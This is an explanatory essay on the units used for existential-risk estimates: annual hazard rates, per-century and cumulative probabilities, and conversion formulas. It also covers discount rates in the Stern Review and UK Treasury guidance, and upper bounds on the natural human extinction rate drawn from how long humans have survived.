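# Units for existential risk: annual rates, per-century and cumulative probabilities

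## What a stated probability of existential catastrophe has to specify

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, and existential risk is the risk of such an event. For more than two decades, philosophers, scientists and forecasters have tried to estimate that risk. They state it as a rate per year, a probability per century, a probability "by 2100", or a percentage with no period specified, so readers can't tell from the figures alone whether two estimates agree.

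The best-known figure is the "1 in 6" from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which even careful readers restate in incompatible ways. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) introduces an interview with Ord by giving the figure as the chance of humanity "being extinguished this century". During the interview, Wiblin describes Ord's estimates as chances of human extinction within the next hundred years. Ord meant the chance that "humanity fails to make it through this century with our potential intact", which includes an irrevocable collapse of civilization as well as extinction.

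Anyone who wants to use this figure, or one like it, needs to know:

1. which event it covers (extinction, existential catastrophe, or a lesser global catastrophe);
2. the date on which the period starts;
3. the date on which it ends;
4. the conditions it assumes, if any;
5. the causes it includes;
6. whose judgement it is (one person's, the median or mean of a group, or the output of a model).

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

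Extinction means that no humans remain, and extinction risk is the probability of that outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

Existential catastrophe is a broader category than human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced the term "existential risk" in this sense in 2002. His definition, as *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes it, covers outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part includes futures in which people survive. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives three examples: a nuclear war or pandemic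 after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilization never returns, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change extreme enough to cause a massive and permanent drop in the number of people the Earth can support.

Greaves also describes extinctions that are arguably not catastrophes. Humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. It might also evolve into a different species, or be replaced by successors, perhaps artificial ones, with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being. Of these, only replacement by artificial successors could plausibly happen within a century, and Ord simply counts extinction as one form of existential catastrophe. On that usage, extinction risk cannot exceed existential risk over the same period, which gives readers a quick way to check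 the consistency of any source that publishes both.

The wider term, "existential catastrophe", is vague. Greaves's favoured definitions require the loss of "a large fraction" of the expected value of humanity's future, and she allows that the fraction might be 90% or 50%. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, call the usual definition "deeply ambiguous" because it depends on unsettled long-term values. They define global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing 25% of the world's population, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within a given timeframe. Global decimation risk is their term for the same thing with a 10% loss. They concede that these thresholds are partly arbitrary, and another proposal, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. A quarter of today's population is about two billion people,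 so two writers can both estimate "global catastrophic risk" using death tolls that differ by a factor of about 200.

The three events are not nested with global catastrophe as the broadest, so a probability of global catastrophe is not an upper bound on existential risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses any meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, possibly while people continue to live in material prosperity. This would be an existential catastrophe, but it could happen without any deaths and would fall short of Kemp and colleagues' threshold for a global catastrophe.

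A 2022 US act, whose definitions appear in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, adds a further meaning by defining "existential risk" as the potential for human extinction only. The informal term "p(doom)" means someone's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write that the term typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century, but in the same introduction they define "AI doom" as extinction or other catastrophic outcomes. A p(doom) of 20% is therefore hard to interpret unless the person giving it says which definition they are using.

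### Dates, conditions, causes and authorship

Ord uses "this century" and "the next hundred years" more or less interchangeably. In Oxford Alumni's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he gave 1 in 6 as the chance that humanity does not get through the next hundred years, and in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited* he again described the estimates in *The Precipice* as covering 100 years. Counted from the book's publication, that period ends in 2120, not 2100. The difference is probably unimportant for this figure, since Ord offers it only as roughly right and the extra twenty years should matter less than his margin of error, unless he thinks most of the danger falls after 2100. The start date is a bigger problem as the figure ages. Ord finished the text well before it was published, so the hundred years began around 2019. A reader in late 2026 who quotes "1 in 6 over the next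 hundred years" has moved the period about seven years later and assumed that the new period is exactly as dangerous as the old one.

A stated probability also has to specify what counts as happening inside the window. Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come long before anyone dies. If climate change passed a point of no return in 2090 and destroyed civilization in 2400, he would count it in this century. With an asteroid, the critical moment is the last one at which people could have launched a deflection mission or started stockpiling food. Someone who dates catastrophes by the deaths would put the same events in a different period. Sometimes contemporaries could not date the event. In an example from Greaves, a dictatorship takes over the world, advanced AI makes its rule permanent, and only the inner circle knows. On her preferred reading,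 the catastrophe is the takeover, not the later discovery that nobody can undo it. A forecast covering such an event might be impossible to score even after its deadline.

An estimate can also be conditional or unconditional. A conditional estimate holds given some other event or policy, while an unconditional one averages over everything that might happen, including how people respond. Ord's 1 in 6 is unconditional, so it already allows for the efforts he expects humanity to make. His estimate is about 1 in 3 if humanity carries on mostly ignoring the risks. Citing 1 in 6 as the risk of doing nothing therefore understates the risk he estimates for that case by about half.

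The total covers every cause, including ones that nobody has yet foreseen. It is less clear what each component covers. Ord puts the risk from "unaligned artificial intelligence" at 1 in 10, but a forum writer called MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, could not tell whether that phrase included people deliberately misusing an obedient AI system, systems making catastrophic mistakes while following instructions, or AI unintentionally destabilizing nuclear strategy. If the 1 in 10 excludes these risks and they are not negligible, Ord's figure for all AI risk would be higher. Growiec and Prettner model only scenarios in which AI takes over, and state that accidents and malicious use would add further risk.

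A stated probability also has to specify whose estimate it is. The figure "1 in 6" is one man's judgement. A group's figure should be labelled as a median or a mean, because the two can differ enormously when opinions are this scattered. Suppose five experts answer 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 5% and 40%. Their median is 1% and their mean is a little over 9%, and a newspaper could report either as "what experts think". A model's output may not be anyone's judgement, since it depends on assumptions that the modeller may not believe.

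### Rates, periods and survival

A thought experiment helps distinguish four common quantities. It starts with 1,000 worlds like this one, and every year 1% of those still intact suffer an existential catastrophe. Ten worlds are lost in the first year, leaving 990. In the second year, 1% of the 990 are lost, which is slightly fewer than ten. About 366 worlds remain intact after a hundred years, and about 134 after two hundred.

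The *hazard rate* is the instantaneous rate at which catastrophe strikes, given that it has not yet happened. People usually quote it per year. Here it stays at about 1% a year throughout, even though the number of worlds falling each year drops from ten to fewer than four by the end of the first century, simply because fewer are left to fall. (Strictly, 1% is the loss over a whole year, and the instantaneous rate that produces it is about 1.005%. At rates this low the distinction rarely matters.)

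The *period risk* is the probability of catastrophe within a stated period, given survival to its start. It is 63% for the first century and also 63% for the second, because about 232 of the 366 worlds that survive the first century suffer a catastrophe in the second.

The *cumulative risk* is the probability of catastrophe at any time between a start date and an end date. It is 87% from the beginning of the experiment to the end of the second century. Cumulative risk and period risk are equal over the first century, which is probably why people confuse them. The *survival probability* is one minus the cumulative risk, so it is 37% after one century and 13% after two.

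"Cumulative" risk can mean risk accumulated over time or risk combined across causes. The 2022 act, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§823 Report Required*, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to obtain expert estimates of "cumulative" catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. A later clause contrasts assessing risk "cumulatively" with assessing it for particular threats, so Congress apparently meant the risk from all causes combined. A clearer name for this is *total existential risk*, the probability that at least one existential catastrophe, from any cause, occurs in the stated period.

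In these terms, Ord's figure is a total existential risk for one period of a century. Of 1,000 worlds in humanity's position around 2020, about 167 would suffer an existential catastrophe within the century. The figure does not specify when in the century these catastrophes would occur, and Ord does not assume the risk is spread evenly. He said in 2020 that the two largest threats on his list, AI and engineered pandemics, could hardly strike the following year but could well do so over the next hundred.

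### How a one-off event can have a probability

Some people doubt that a figure like 1 in 6 means anything, because there is only one real world, not a thousand, and nobody would be left after an extinction to count the outcomes.

On the frequentist view of probability, it is reasonable to doubt a stated chance of human extinction. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, an article by a data scientist, explains the problem using dice and weather forecasts. A die has a 1 in 6 chance of showing a three because threes come up in about a sixth of many rolls. A forecaster who gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain is doing well if it rains after about a sixth of such forecasts. Both examples rely on repeated events, which some natural hazards also provide. Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the Moon to estimate the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike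 in the next century at around 1 in 300 million.

Even for asteroids, though, counting past impacts gives only part of the estimate. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in about one average century in 1.5 million. He put the risk for the coming century at roughly a hundredth of that, because astronomers have plotted the orbits of the large asteroids they have found and none is on course to hit. The long-run frequency is therefore far too high for this century. It also covers only the impact, and whether people would survive one, for instance by stockpiling food, is a matter of judgement. That may partly explain why Ord's own estimate of 1 in 1 million is 300 times Salotti's, since Salotti thinks some human populations would survive an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

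There is no record of comparable catastrophes to count for engineered pathogens and advanced AI, so their probabilities have to be read in the Bayesian sense, as how strongly someone expects an event given what they know. Treating such numbers only as a ranking, as the data scientist suggests, seems too weak. Ord said he published numbers because readers can't tell from a phrase like "serious risk" whether the risk is one in a million or far higher, and they couldn't tell from a ranking either. Still, nobody can check his values directly. One can test a forecaster on other questions and see whether the things they call 10% likely happen a tenth of the time, but it takes some faith to apply that result to unprecedented events a century out.

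Greaves distinguishes two meanings of "degree of belief" that tend to get confused. A subjective credence is the confidence a person has. An evidential probability is the confidence that a body of evidence supports, whether or not anyone has worked it out. If one expert answers 1% and another 10%, both may be reporting their credences accurately, but their answers conflict if they are claims about what the same evidence supports. Greaves also discusses objective chance, which is a feature of the world rather than of anyone's beliefs. President Kennedy may have had this in mind when he put the odds of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

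Ord says his numbers are subjective and that each could easily be three times higher or lower. For his estimate of 1 in 6, that gives a range from 1 in 18 to 1 in 2. MichaelA found this margin surprisingly narrow for the subject. A commenter on the post suggested that it comes from rounding, because rounding to the nearest power of ten can change a number by a factor of about three. This fits Ord's 2024 talk, in which he said he had usually rounded to the nearest factor of 10. If so, the factor of three may reflect rounding as much as any measure of how wrong he might be. Other people's figures are no firmer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that there is no standard method for arriving at a p(doom), and Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) found no uniquely best way to quantify existential risk in general. They also found that researchers in the field still often cite poorly made estimates when sounder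 ones exist.

### Why there are several units

The units differ because people use them in different calculations. Economists want annual rates because their models add up welfare year by year. A benefit due in fifty years counts only if someone is there to receive it, so a yearly probability of catastrophe reduces the weight of each successive year, much as an interest rate does.

Scientists who study natural hazards calculate the average interval between events by dividing the length of a geological or astronomical record by the number of events in it. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review gives an interval of 20 to 30 million years for flood basalts, the vast lava flows implicated in several mass extinctions, and 250 to 500 million years for dangerous stellar explosions near the Earth. Writers on humanity's long-term future use centuries. Ord describes the human past as 2,000 centuries long and argues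 that at the present level of risk only a handful more could follow.

Estimates collected in one place may cover different periods and different outcomes. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a chance of 1 in 120,000 that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits in the coming century and, a few paragraphs later, a probability of human extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000. The second figure is annual, so although it looks about seven times smaller than the first, it comes to roughly 1 in 8,700 over a century, about fourteen times the first figure. Even over the same period, the two are not comparable, because the first is the estimated chance of an impact that people might well survive and the second is an upper limit on the chance that everyone dies.

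## Converting between annual, per-century and other periods

Converting between annual and per-century risk takes one line of arithmetic if the risk is the same every year. This assumption is often doubtful for existential risk, but the constant-rate formulas are still a good starting point because the formula for a changing rate has the same form.

### From one year to many

Let p be the probability of catastrophe in a single year, given survival to the start of that year. The chance of getting through the first year is 1 − p. For a world that has survived the first year, the chance of getting through the second is again 1 − p, so the chance of surviving both is (1 − p)². After n years the survival probability is (1 − p)^n, and the cumulative risk C is the remainder:

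C = 1 − (1 − p)^n

This doesn't require a separate assumption that the years are independent, because each year's p is already conditional on survival so far, and multiplying such conditional probabilities is always valid. The same formula works for any unit of time. Thorstad uses it with centuries in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

The continuous version uses the hazard rate h. Divide each year into m equal slices, each with a risk of h/m. The chance of surviving t years is then (1 − h/m)^(mt), which approaches e^(−ht) as the slices get thinner (e is the constant 2.718...). So:

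C = 1 − e^(−ht)

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this version because a constant extinction risk fits the record of many groups of species well.

The two versions agree exactly when h = −ln(1 − p), where h is the hazard rate, p is the yearly probability and ln is the natural logarithm. The difference between h and p is negligible at low rates but matters at high ones. For example, a yearly probability of 50% corresponds to a hazard rate of 69%.

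### When multiplying is safe

A constant risk of 0.01% a year amounts to 0.995% over a century, so multiplying the annual figure by 100 to get 1% is nearly exact. The error grows with the annual risk. At 0.1% a year, the risk over a century is 9.5%, while multiplying gives 10%. At 1% a year, it is 63%, but multiplying gives 100%, which would make catastrophe certain within the century.

Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years overstates the total because it counts losses among worlds that have already been lost. In the example of 1,000 worlds that lose 1% of the survivors each year, multiplying removes ten worlds every year. But in the last few years of the century, fewer than 400 worlds remain, and the true annual loss is about four.

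If x is the yearly probability multiplied by the number of years, the true cumulative risk is roughly x − x²/2 when x is small. Multiplication therefore overstates the risk by a fraction of about x/2, which is one part in 100 when x is 2% and one part in 20 when x is 10%. Existential risk estimates are rarely accurate to one part in 20, so multiplication is adequate when x is below about 10%. Above that, the exact formula is better. The product is always an upper bound on the true risk.

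### From many years back to one

Rearranging the two formulas gives the yearly figure from a cumulative one:

p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

h = −ln(1 − C) / t

Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk over a century, for example, implies a survival probability of 5/6, or 0.8333. The hundredth root of 5/6 is 0.99818, so the constant yearly risk is 0.18%. The tenth root is 0.9819, so the risk over a decade is 1.8%. For thirty years, the period the US act of 2022 specifies, the survival probability is 5/6 raised to the power 30/100, or 0.947, so the risk is 5.3%.

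Dividing a 1 in 6 risk per century by 100 gives 0.167% a year, which is about a twelfth too low. The shortfall grows with the size of the risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more. Dividing 30% by five gives 6% a century, but the exact figure is 6.9%, which is also the figure in a copy of Aird's (2020) database of published estimates. For a 90% risk over a century, division gives 0.9% a year, but the true rate is 2.3%.

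The table gives equivalents at a constant rate. The last column shows what multiplying the yearly figure by 100 would produce.

| Per year | Per ten years | Per hundred years | Yearly figure × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.995% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 0.105% | 1.05% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 0.182% | 1.8% | 16.7% (1 in 6) | 18.2% |
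| 0.2% | 2.0% | 18.1% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 50% |
| 0.69% | 6.7% | 50% | 69% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 2.28% | 20.6% | 90% | 228% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | 500% |

### Return periods and waiting times

Engineers and geologists often describe a hazard by its return period, the average interval between events. A "1 in 100 years" flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The chance of at least one such flood in a century is 63%, as in the table. About 37% of centuries have none, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more.

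Nor does such a flood become "overdue". At a constant rate, 99 quiet years leave the chance for the hundredth year at 1%.

Dividing 100 by a long return period in years gives the probability per century. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an interval of 20 to 30 million years between flood basalts, which converts to a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 300,000 per century. Division is accurate enough here because the probability is so small.

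Existential catastrophes don't recur, so the equivalent of a return period is the expected waiting time, the average time until the catastrophe across many worlds with the same constant rate h. Adding up the survival probability e^(−ht) over all future time gives 1/h. At the rate implied by Ord's 1 in 6 over a century, that is about 550 years. This average overstates how long a typical world lasts, because a few worlds survive much longer than most. Half the worlds would have had the catastrophe after ln 2/h, or 0.693/h, which is about 380 years.

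### When the rate changes

If the hazard rate varies from year to year, the survival formula still works with the average rate in place of the constant one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write the probability of surviving to time t as e^(−Θt), where Θ is the average of the hazard rate μ(s) over the interval:

Θ = (1/t) × ∫ μ(s) ds, integrated from 0 to t

A cumulative probability gives the average rate over its period, but not the timing of the risk. Ord's 1 in 6 chance over a century implies an average hazard rate of 0.182% a year. The rate could be 0.182% throughout, or 0.91% for the first twenty years and zero for the remaining eighty. The risk over the first decade would be 1.8% in the first case and 8.7% in the second. It would be zero if all the risk fell in the last twenty years of the century. So "0.18% a year" is a fair restatement of Ord's figure as an average, but it isn't his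 estimate for any particular year.

A constant risk that gives the same cumulative risk as a varying one has to be calculated from the average hazard rate. Averaging the period probabilities gives a different answer when risks are large. Suppose one century carries a 50% risk and the next a 10% risk. The chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, so the cumulative risk is 55%. The mean of the two risks is 30%, but two centuries at 30% give a cumulative risk of only 51%. It takes a constant risk of about 33% a century to give 55%.

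Thorstad calculated in his post that a constant risk per century could be no higher than a little over one in a million for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years. A commenter asked whether this figure was an average over ten million different centuries or assumed that every century is equally dangerous. Thorstad replied that a constant rate can be treated roughly as an average if risk varies little between centuries, but that this is misleading if risk varies a lot. Two futures can have the same chance of reaching the billionth year and still differ greatly in how long humanity typically lasts. If most of the risk comes early, humanity typically survives for much less time in the cases where it doesn't reach the billionth year.

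### "By 2100", "this century" and "the next 100 years"

These three phrases once described nearly the same period. In December 2026 they no longer do.

"By 2100" most naturally means before 1 January 2100, which is 73 years away, but it can also mean by the end of 2100, which is 74 years away. A question about human extinction on the forecasting site Metaculus, listed in Aird's database, avoids this ambiguity by asking whether there will be zero living humans on 1 January 2100.

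"This century" strictly runs to the end of 2100, although many people would end it a year earlier. Its start date is a larger problem. If the phrase covers the whole century from 2001, nearly 26 years have already passed without an existential catastrophe. If it covers only the years that remain, the window is 73 or 74 years.

"The next 100 years" now ends in December 2126.

At a constant rate, a 1 in 6 risk over the next 100 years means a 12.5% risk before 2100. If 1 in 6 is instead the risk before 2100, the risk over the next 100 years is 22%. A reader who assumes the wrong period could be off by a factor of about 1.3.

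A probability with a fixed deadline should also shrink as the deadline approaches, unless new evidence points to a higher risk. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction before 2100. Over the remaining 92 years, that is equivalent to a constant risk of 0.23% a year. Someone who accepted that rate in 2008, and has since learned only that humanity has survived, should in 2026 put the risk before 2100 at about 15%. Still giving 19% in 2026 would mean raising the yearly risk by about a quarter.

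### The Stern Review and catastrophe in discount rates

Probably the most influential use of an annual extinction rate was in a review of the economics of climate change, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the UK government and which was published in 2006. Stern had to compare the cost of cutting emissions now with damage decades or centuries away, so he needed a discount rate, the yearly rate at which an analyst reduces the weight of later costs and benefits.

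Part of a discount rate usually reflects pure time preference, a preference for having good things sooner simply because it is sooner. Stern thought it wrong to give people's welfare less weight because they are born later. He discounted future welfare only for the possibility that those people will never be born, using an extinction rate of 0.1% a year. The weight on welfare t years ahead is then e^(−0.001t), which is also the probability that anyone is alive at that time. A hazard rate h and a rate of pure time preference δ can be added together, because multiplying e^(−ht) by e^(−δt) gives e^(−(h+δ)t).

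The review tabulated humanity's chances of survival if different rates were taken literally as annual chances of extinction. At 0.1% a year, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving ten years and a 90.5% chance of surviving a hundred. The hundred-year chance falls to 61% at 0.5%, 37% at 1% and 22% at 1.5%. Economic models had often used rates of 1% or more for time preference, and the table showed how extreme those rates look as extinction risks.

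People have since quoted Stern's annual 0.1% as an estimate that humanity has a nearly 10% chance of dying out this century. Aird's database leaves it out, with a note that it "was not actually meant as an estimate". That seems right, because the number is a modelling allowance and few people would defend its long-term implications as a forecast. It implies that humanity will last only 1,000 more years on average and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000.

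Official discount rates have been vaguer about catastrophe than Stern was. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for UK officials issued in February, built up a rate of 3.5% from 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for expected income growth, and 1% for "catastrophic risk", labelled L. The guidance described L as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as disruption from natural disasters, plus a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to be larger when people are richer. It would therefore be a mistake to read L as a yearly chance of extinction, which would imply a 63% risk per century and an annual rate ten times Stern's. L was still a large part of the discount rate for health benefits, making up two-thirds of the 1.5%.

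*Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury by Freeman and Groom (2026), found that L mixed existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of projects becoming obsolete "each in unspecified quantities". It recommended keeping the 1% but justifying it purely as a premium for projects' tendency to pay off in good times. It also proposed a new term of −0.5% for rare disasters such as deep recessions.

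The risk of extinction raises the discount rate, because benefits are worthless if nobody is left to receive them. But the risk of a disaster that people survive lowers it, because survivors who are poorer than expected gain more from each pound set aside for them. For projects that pay off mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness, Freeman and Groom recommended an overall rate of 1.5% for the first thirty years, half the 3% they proposed for standard projects. A benefit of £1 million in thirty years is worth about £412,000 today at 3% and £640,000 at 1.5%.

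The government has since cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, and University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Neither rate can be read as an estimate of extinction risk.

### Checks that catch errors

Multiplying an annual probability by the number of years overstates the cumulative probability. The error is obvious when the result exceeds 100%, as when 2% a year over 100 years gives 200%. It is harder to spot when 0.7% a year gives 70%, which looks plausible, although the right answer is about 50%. Any product above 10% is therefore worth recalculating. A hazard rate, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months and an 86% probability of catastrophe within the year.

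Converting a result back to the original unit catches slips that are otherwise hard to see. Thorstad wanted the per-century risk that would leave a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years, and gave it as 1.6 in a million. Over ten million centuries, that rate gives a survival chance of about 1 in 9 million; the rate he needed is 1.84 in a million. In a passing illustration, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a 1 in 200 million chance of surviving 200,000 years. Their own formula gives e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. Neither slip affects either argument, but both show how sensitive survival over very long periods is to small changes in the rate.

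The probability of a catastrophe by 2100 can't be lower than the probability by 2050, because a catastrophe that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. If a publication gives 5% for 2050 and 3% for 2100, the second number may really be the risk between 2050 and 2100, or the two may come from different people or refer to different events. When the two probabilities are consistent, the risk between the dates is the later probability minus the earlier one, divided by the chance of surviving to the earlier date. With 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, that is 0.07/0.95, or 7.4% for the second half of the century. The average hazard rate is then about 0.22% a year up to 2050 and 0.15% a year afterwards, so a forecaster who gave those two probabilities but believes the annual risk is rising should revise at least one of them.

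## Estimating the natural extinction rate from how long humans have survived

The natural background rate, the rate of human extinction from natural causes alone, probably has better evidence behind it than any other part of existential risk. Humans have lived with asteroids, eruptions and disease for hundreds of thousands of years without going extinct.

Nobody can measure the natural extinction rate directly, since *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct. Researchers could add up the probabilities of known hazards, but those probabilities are uncertain and some hazards may be missing. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead used only how long humans have survived. Their method covers every natural cause at once, including any not yet discovered, but it gives only an upper bound, and the true rate could be far lower.

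### From a survival record to a bound

If humans have existed for t years and the extinction rate has been a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving that long is e^(−μt). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat this as the likelihood of μ, meaning the probability that humanity would have survived this long if μ were the true rate. For example, a rate of 1 in 20,000 per year would have given humans about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 200,000 years, so a rate that high is hard to believe.

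To get a bound, they choose the smallest likelihood L they are willing to tolerate and solve for the rate:

μ = −ln(L) / t

With L at one in ten and t at 200,000 years, μ is 2.30/200,000, or 1 in 87,000 a year. With L at one in a million, it is 13.8/200,000, or 1 in 14,000 a year. The paper describes the annual risk as "likely" to be below the lower of these rates and "almost guaranteed" to be below the higher one. Over a century they come to 0.11% and 0.7%. (Strictly, the likelihoods are relative to that of a rate of 1 in 100 million a year. Survival would have been 99.8% probable at that rate, so the comparison changes nothing.)

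The bound tightens in proportion to the length of the record, and there are several places to start counting:

| Start of the record | Years | "Likely" bound, per year | Per century | "Almost guaranteed" bound, per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.4% |
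| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 0.04% | 1 in 43,000 | 0.2% |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 145,000 | 0.07% |

The most quoted bound, 1 in 870,000, comes from the longest record, the two million years that the genus *Homo* has survived. It applies to the extinction of the whole genus, which survived the loss of *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* because it included other species. Using the bound for *Homo sapiens* assumes that one species is now as durable as the genus was. The bounds from the 200,000-year record are weaker but don't need that assumption.

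The rate is "likely" below 1 in 87,000 in the sense that humanity would have had only a 10% chance of surviving this long at that rate. This does not mean there is a 90% chance that the rate is lower. Calculating that chance requires a prior, a view about which rates were plausible before looking at the record. Someone who thought all rates equally plausible would end up giving a 10% chance to rates above 1 in 87,000. Someone who spread their belief evenly across orders of magnitude, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, would give those rates only about 0.6%. The one-in-a-million standard leaves much less room for such disagreement. Someone who initially thought a rate of 1 in 14,000 was a thousand times more probable than a negligible rate should end up thinking it a thousand times less probable.

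### The survivorship objection

Nobody would be here to examine the record if natural causes had wiped out humanity. If species take a long time to develop science, every species that does so will have a long record of survival, however dangerous its world was.

The bias is larger when a catastrophe makes later observers less likely. Suppose a catastrophe strikes half of 1,000 planets, and intelligent life later appears on all the planets it missed but on only a tenth of those it struck. Observers then exist on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. Observers who used that frequency as their estimate would understate a 50% risk by a factor of 5.5. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) used a toy model of this selection effect and proposed an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" to measure the bias. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010),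 Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers, including large impacts and supereruptions.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that these unobservable histories distort estimates in the way survivorship bias does. One reason for doubt is that observers are more common where catastrophes are rare. Our existence is therefore some evidence of a low rate, which offsets the effect of catastrophes missing from the record.

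Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the objection more than that. Their correction takes the existence of observers for granted and so gets no evidence from it. They suppose that humans become observers, capable of something like dating fossils, at some time S after the species appears, and that extinction comes at time T. The corrected likelihood is the probability that humanity has lasted longer than t, given that observers arose before extinction:

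P(T > t | T > S, μ)

The answer depends on what governs S, and they tried four possibilities.

In the simplest model, observers arise by chance at a constant rate, as they might if language came from a lucky mutation. If observers typically take 20,000 years to arise, the "almost guaranteed" bound rises from 6.9 to 7.3 per 100,000 years. Even when the typical wait is far longer than the age of the universe, the corrected likelihood only rises to (1 + μt)e^(−μt). The two bounds then become roughly 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 12,000 a year, or 0.2% and 0.8% a century.

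The effect is so small because a high extinction rate also limits how long the survivors have existed. A species that typically lasts 1,000 years but would typically need a million to produce observers nearly always dies out first. In the rare cases where it does produce them, it takes about 1,000 years on average, because it is unlikely to survive much longer than that. Those observers would find that their species had a short history, so a record of 200,000 years is still strong evidence against a high rate.

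The same reasoning applies when the chance of becoming observers rises over time, perhaps with population, or when several developments must happen in sequence. With two steps, the survivors in a world that dangerous typically find a survival record of about 2,000 years. The bias grows as the chance rises more steeply or the number of steps increases, since both make it less likely that observers appear early.

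The fixed-time model is the extreme case. Observers appear after exactly τ years, so every species that produces them has a record at least that long, and the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − τ)). Only the years after τ provide evidence about the extinction rate. If τ were 195,000 years, the 200,000-year record would be no more informative than a 5,000-year one, and the "likely" bound would rise to about 1 in 2,200 a year, or 4.5% a century.

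Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because cultural and biological change always involves some chance. They also calculate how rigid the timing would have to be for a rate of 1 in 14,000 to produce a record as long as humanity's. It would take about 16 developments occurring in sequence, and the probability of completing them within 100,000 years would be below 0.02%. They cite archaeological evidence that the timing was less rigid than this. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This suggests the timing was loose, but the evidence is indirect, because people made art long before they could date fossils.

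### Checks against other species and known hazards

Other species provide a check that hardly depends on when observers arose, because an ancient mammal's extinction has little to do with whether anyone is around to study it. The highest estimate Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or 1 in 556,000 a year for a single species. Another fossil estimate is 0.4, or 1 in 2.5 million a year. Methods based on genetic family trees give still lower rates, though other researchers have criticized these methods.

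The survival times of early humans and their relatives are also consistent with a low natural extinction rate. Their species lasted a median of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. If the extinction rate is constant, the corrected median implies an extinction probability of about 1 in 1.4 million per year.

All these rates are well below the bounds from 200,000 years, but the highest mammal rate is above the 1 in 870,000 bound. The cross-checks therefore support the weaker bounds better than that one. *Homo sapiens* may be safer than a typical mammal because people are numerous and widespread and eat almost anything, but species with large bodies and long generations sometimes have a higher extinction risk.

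The frequencies of individual hazards are another test. If one hazard known to be fatal struck more often than the bound allows, the bound would have to be wrong. The intervals below are the ones the paper lists, with the equivalent chance per century:

| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
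| Eruption of 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 or 1.1 million years | 1 in 170 or 1 in 11,000 |
| Flood basalt | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
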